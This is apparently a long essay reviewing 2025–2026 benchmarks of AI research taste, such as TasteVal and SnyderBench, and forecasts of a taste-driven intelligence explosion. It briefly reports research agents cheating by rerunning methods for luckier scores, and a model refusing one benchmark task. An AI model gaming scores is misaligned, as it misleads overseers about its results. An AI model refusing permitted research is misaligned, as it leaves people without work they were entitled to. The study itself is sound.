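GPT-4 beat Snyder on design only 9% of the time. Early models typically suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't show whether the policy caused any difference between them. From January 2026, nearly all the new models beat him more than half the time. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who a policy affects. 杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the test, that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design.

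Progress on questions was much slower. No OpenAI model, and no model from before 2026, won more than half its comparisons. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder. 杨 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which was very strong on design, did worse on questions than some of OpenAI's cheaper models.

Both results depend on whose work the models' ideas were compared with. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since become much more demanding about evidence of cause and effect, so a model trained on recent work has an advantage on design. Snyder also had to find real data and make each design work, while the models only had to describe a design. The prompting study showed how good an idea can look before anyone tries it.

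The comparison of research questions favors Snyder because it sets each model's typical attempt against some of the most cited work of an outstanding career. The experts in the prompting study, by contrast, had submitted fairly ordinary ideas. A model's questions could therefore be better than those of most political scientists and still lose to Snyder's.

There may also be no clear standard for a good question. Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better, and they suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. But if the graders had disagreed at random, the models would have scored near 50%, sometimes above and sometimes below. No OpenAI model scored above 50%, which suggests at least a weak shared preference for Snyder's questions, though that preference could come from the AI graders.

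### Why do the two tests disagree?

IdeaTaste seems to show that models find the right problems but not the right methods, while SnyderBench seems to show that they have good methods but poor questions. One obvious difference is which models they tested. IdeaTaste used mostly small, cheap models, and one of the better-known ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025, before the jump in design that Hall and Myers observed. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the best 2026 model designs machine learning experiments better than experts do when someone else has chosen the problem. The strongest models would therefore probably write better research plans than the models in IdeaTaste did. It is less certain that they would match more human ideas, since the newer models in IdeaTaste matched fewer than the older ones.

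Stronger models have still struggled to invent methods in machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent frontier models had to discover a new training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. Their best effort achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes another test, in which a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on each of two research questions from recent papers. It ran hundreds of experiments competently, but settled on hypotheses too early and didn't go back when a method failed. The papers' authors gave its work 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other. The two tests cover only three research questions, but they make it unlikely that the weak results on approaches in IdeaTaste are due only to the models being small.

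A better explanation is that "method" means different things in the two fields. A political scientist who wants to know whether a policy changed how people vote can choose from a known set of designs, and textbooks explain what makes each one convincing. The hard part is finding a situation that fits one of them. In much of machine learning, the method is what researchers are trying to discover, so they can't choose it from a list. Models could be good at applying recorded standards for evidence and still be poor at inventing techniques that work. That would fit the results of all these tests, including the failure of many prompting ideas once researchers tried them.

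The tests also set very different standards for a good problem. To match a problem in IdeaTaste, a model only has to propose something that at least one research group also worked on. Many such problems are well known, like making models cheaper to run, and papers from 2025 list them. A question wins on SnyderBench only if it seems more valuable than one that made a famous scholar's reputation. A model that had learned from the literature what a field works on, but not which questions matter most, would score well on IdeaTaste and badly on SnyderBench.

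## What do models gain from running experiments and seeing results?

In most of the tests so far, models judged or proposed research without finding out how it went. If taste comes from experience, their judgment should improve once they can run experiments and see the results.

A model can keep what it learns from an experiment in its context or its weights. Its context is the text it can read while it works, including its instructions, notes and results so far. Using it is a little like looking up last week's result in a notebook. Lessons kept there don't change the model itself, and they disappear when the project ends unless someone saves the text. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Changing them is more like a researcher no longer being tempted by a certain kind of bad idea, and the lesson affects every later project.

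### Forty hours on one chip

TasteVal, the October 2026 test by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures how well a model learns within a single project. Its eight tasks come from AI research and range from selecting training data to making a model resist harmful requests. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar, unused one. In it, the tested model must choose a training set of 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small language model on the selection and measures its average error on good text in each language.

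All nine languages count equally, but the pool contains more than 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu. The researcher has to decide whether to repeat the Zulu pages, and how often, and how much spam to remove if strict filtering leaves too little Basque. She can't calculate the answers, so she has to choose the most informative experiments.

In TasteVal, the model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the comparison. The tested model gets 40 hours on one GPU per attempt and can run only one experiment at a time. Thinking time doesn't count towards the 40 hours, but the whole attempt must finish within 120 hours. The model sees a score for each solution it tries, but its final score comes from separate data that it never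 sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budgets and the same model writing their code. They first spent 4 to 16 hours reading the literature, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A model's typical run on each task was compared with the best expert attempt, out of about three people.

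### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours to reach her final score, and the model reaches that score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model needs 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 4, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

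The average across runs and tasks is a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as fast as the expert on one task and half as fast on another gets a multiplier of 1. A very weak model may never match even the expert's first solution, so comparing the two directly reveals little. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of about the same age, then use models that overlap with two references to convert the result to the expert scale.

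A separate measure ignores speed and compares final scores, with 0 for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the expert's.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% range | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
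| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts. The ranges are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives it almost the same multiplier, 2.25. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

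Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% range 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores, however, have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

The two trends probably differ because progress slows towards the end of a project. If an expert spends her last 20 hours raising her score from 0.95 to 1.00, a slightly better researcher might reach 1.00 in half the time and still finish only a little ahead. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' compute to match their scores, but its final solutions were only about 14% better on the test's scale.

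### How the models used their results

Newer models kept learning from their results for longer. Older ones, such as o1, often made little progress after their first solution and mostly adjusted that solution's settings. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

The experts were better at telling real improvements from luck. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores, so a small gain may be due to chance. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

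Models also got more out of each experiment when they thought longer. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. In another version, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written a set amount or the current experiment had finished. It began to make numerical predictions before seeing results, as Nanda advises researchers to do, and to list conditions for stopping an experiment early. The ordinary version needed 1.38 times as much computing as this one, but the 95% range is 0.86 to 2.18, so the difference could be due to chance.

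To measure foresight separately, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The models could read about earlier experiments in the same run and see their scores. They divided each prediction error by the typical change from one score to the next in that run. Always predicting that the score would stay the same gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would average at least 0.21, because scores vary when an experiment is repeated. The best models' errors are about halfway between these figures, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. Progress has been gradual, so better foresight doesn't obviously explain why the compute multiplier began to rise so much faster in December 2025.

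The models relied heavily on having a clear score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the scores in a variant of four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts who set the standard had the scores, and might also have done worse without them. Both models nearly always built their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

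Neither the models nor the experts invented a new component. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access sort 540 of the models' final solutions into four classes: known recipes with adjusted settings, new combinations of known components, solutions with a substantially modified component, and solutions with a component that did not exist in the literature. None fell in the last class, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were adjusted recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% included a modified component. In principle, someone who knew the literature well could therefore have assembled any of these solutions, but the difficulty was in finding out which combination worked on the task.

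### Did the results themselves help?

TasteVal provides little evidence about strategic taste, because the models don't choose the problem and they usually get a score within hours. It also doesn't show how much the models gained from experience, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not test a model that had to plan all its experiments before seeing any results. A high multiplier could come from learning during the run, from good ideas the model already had from pretraining, or from practice on similar tasks in reinforcement learning.

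In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly this comparison. They built a system that turns written ideas into code, runs them and reports the scores. Models used it on two tasks: training a small language model faster, and improving a method for teaching a model to solve mathematics problems. In each round, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas. From the second round on, it could read earlier ideas and their scores. It used some of its proposals to combine or vary successful ideas and the rest to try something different.

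On the first problem, they also had GPT-5 propose the same number of ideas without seeing any results. The two versions did about equally well in the first round, as expected, but after that the version with results was well ahead. This is direct evidence that models can use experience within a project, although it comes from one model, one problem and 240 ideas. Part of the gain may have come from varying the ideas that had already scored best, which doesn't take much judgment.

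Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving from experiment results over ten rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. In the mathematics problem, Sonnet 4.5 found a simpler training rule that worked well and spent the remaining rounds on variations of it. It reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting method and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. In the other problem, the best solution cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human specialists competing on a public leaderboard had reached 2.1 minutes.

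Anthropic instead compared its models with its researchers at single decisions, using 129 moments from research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude models read the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

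These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one group or the other, a model with these scores would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time:

0.64 × w + 0.20 × (1 − w) > 0.50, so w > 0.68

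Here w is the share of decisions on which the researcher chose badly. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to guess the outcome of the model's.

### Experience that changes the weights

Si and colleagues also tried to make the lessons permanent by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas for the same two problems. The reward was the score an idea achieved when the system ran it, or zero if the code failed. The model therefore learned from experiments, rather than from predictions of citations as Tong and colleagues' idea generator had.

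On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy of the model's ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of 256 ideas each. But the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement, even after the model had tried about 10,000 ideas. The final average was also below the 48.0% accuracy of the method the model was trying to improve, partly because failed ideas counted as zero.

On the other problem, the model learned to favor versions of two simple changes to the training program. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at first and 119 by the end. The model also came to reason more briefly before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning were less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training discouraged them.

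Suppose, for example, that one idea always runs and scores 50%, while a more ambitious idea scores 65% when its code works, which happens only 40% of the time.

| Idea | Chance that it runs | Score if it runs | Average reward | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ambitious | 40% | 65% | 26% | 65% |

Training a model on average reward favours safe ideas, although a researcher would gain more from trying an ambitious one several times. Supervisors can create the same problem by rewarding students for every finished project, which teaches them to choose projects they are sure to finish.

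The result shows that a large amount of first-hand experience is not enough to improve a model's taste. What the model learns from that experience depends on what counts as success. Experience might still improve taste under other conditions. Si and colleagues used one fairly small model and a standard training method, and the system that wrote the code sometimes failed on promising ideas. They briefly tried showing the model earlier results and penalising repetitive ideas, without clear gains.

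### Does the learner have to choose?

Some supporters of learning from experience argue that taste depends on controlling one's own exploration. They reason that training strengthens whatever the learner did that led to success, so it can improve only the skills the learner used. A student who chooses a question, designs the experiment and sees the result gets feedback on both the question and the design. If her supervisor hands her the experiment, she gets practice only in carrying it out. A model in pretraining has even less control, because it predicts text that others chose and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. On this view, the model can't learn how to choose questions and experiments just by reading about the ones researchers chose.

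The argument has some support from psychology. In a classic experiment, Held and Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten in each pair walked around a chamber while the other rode in a small gondola and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to coordinate their movements normally with what they saw.

For the same reason, taste learned from the literature might be conventional. Great researchers sometimes reject an assumption that nearly everyone in their field accepts, as Einstein did when he gave up the idea that time is the same for every observer. A learner who only absorbs other people's judgments has little reason to do this, but seeing their own experiments repeatedly contradict the accepted view would give them one.

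But coordinating movement is very different from choosing a research project, and people can improve some kinds of judgment by studying examples that others produced, as the X-ray training showed. The experiment by Si and colleagues also indicates that control isn't sufficient for taste, though it might still be necessary. Their model chose its own ideas and received the results, but its choices became more conventional. A defender of the argument could reply that the model never chose the problem or the measure of success, and that pretraining had fixed most of its habits before reinforcement learning began.

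### When progress is easy to measure

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger comparison between people's ideas and those of models that could learn from results. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it in about 30 minutes and tried again.

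Three to five tests measured each behaviour. The score on each was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 50% of the possible improvement on one test and 8% on another would score √(0.50 × 0.08), or 20%. A method that made no improvement on one of the tests would score zero, even if it did well on the other. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test secret from the agents. The agents' top method improved results on the secret test for all ten behaviours.

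For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. They averaged 2.5 years of experience and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities achieved any improvement by this measure.

The contest was uneven because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150, so luck raised its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence of the value of feedback than of who has better taste. If the agents worked at a steady pace, they needed roughly 20 attempts to beat the best human idea, which suggests that their first guesses were not especially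 good.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human taste would give the agents a better start. In 30 runs, the agent began with one of the researchers' ideas and could drop it later. In another 30, the agent chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. A good first choice matters far more when each attempt takes a year than when an attempt takes half an hour and the score is reliable, as it did here.

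The literature still shaped what the agents tried. On excessive agreement with users, 98% of their methods followed the approach of one earlier paper. On two other behaviours, they switched to a different type of training when it scored better. They seem to have taken their general direction from published work and used results to refine and occasionally change it.

Some agents also learned to exploit noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. An agent that does this is learning from its results, but it isn't learning which ideas are good.

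### Can many copies pool their experience?

Few researchers finish enough projects in a career to tell modest skill from luck. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model and let each read what the others found, or train the next model on all their records.

*You can't skip exploration*, an essay on research and learning, divides research output into three factors: how many experiments a researcher runs, how much she learns from each, and how well she chooses them. Running many copies of a model clearly increases the first. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and shared their findings. In 800 combined hours of work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23% of it in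 roughly a week. But the agents had far more working hours, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

That project doesn't show how much the sharing contributed. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the forum where the five agents posted their results, and the score on the problem of excessive agreement with users fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the initial literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that both published work and shared experience were useful. The forum was itself a kind of literature, unusually complete because it included failures.

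Copies may add less than their number suggests, because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3 between copies, 100 copies are equivalent to about three independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3. Different instructions might make the copies more independent. But giving five agents five different human ideas to start from did not improve their results in tests by Chen and colleagues, so similarity among agents may matter less when a reliable score quickly exposes mistakes.

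Running more copies also doesn't shorten an experiment. If a project takes a year, 1,000 copies can finish 1,000 projects, but none can use the others' results to choose a better project until the year is over. A single researcher whose experiments take a day can go through hundreds of rounds of learning in the same time. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly say of their own measure that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster of chips only allows more experiments in each round. Pooling results should therefore help most with tactical taste. For strategic taste, pooling could solve the problem of small samples, but finding out which research problems had been worth choosing would still take years.

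### How forecasts use research taste

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into three stages. First, AI systems take over all the coding at a leading AI company. Then their research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the last stage, AI systems do all the research, and the question is how quickly they can improve their successors.

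In the model, research progress depends on taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and one in the top 0.1% has a taste of 3.7, so she gets 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. Once coding is automated, the number of experiments depends mainly on the supply of chips, so better taste becomes the main way to speed up research.

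This could lead to what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. AI systems would improve their own taste, use it to improve AI further, and make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last, without more chips or better coding. The singularity would happen if taste improved faster than new ideas became harder to find.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and each doubling makes the next one require twice as much research effort. If taste quadruples with each doubling, the next doublings would take 6 months, then 3, and so on, and progress would accelerate until it met physical limits. If taste improves by only 50% each time, the next doublings would take 16 months, then about 21.

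*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online discussion of this idea, takes it to an extreme and suggests that a researcher with enough taste would not need new experiments, because she could work out everything she needed for the next step from experiments others had already done. Current models are far from this, since even when they are given earlier results, they are only about halfway to the best possible predictions in TasteVal.

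Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for general ability. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on this index. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators of the AI Futures Model, had assumed a doubling about every 8 points in his settings for the model. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his assumption with their estimate and ran 10,000 simulations.

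| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The median moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 95% range for their estimate is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original assumption. The calculation uses the compute multiplier, which has accelerated, rather than the final scores, which haven't. It assumes that the recent trend will continue, and that taste improves as fast in large company projects as in tasks that use one chip and give quick, clear scores. AI Futures Project warns that only some of its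 model's settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo also trusts the model more on when AI will automate research than on how fast AI will improve afterward.

The weakest assumption is that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, above all choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts it measures. This is doubtful because models' research questions improved much more slowly than their designs in SnyderBench, and Baig and colleagues found that even the best model was worse than researchers at choosing between proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their figures are upper bounds if problem choice does lag behind.
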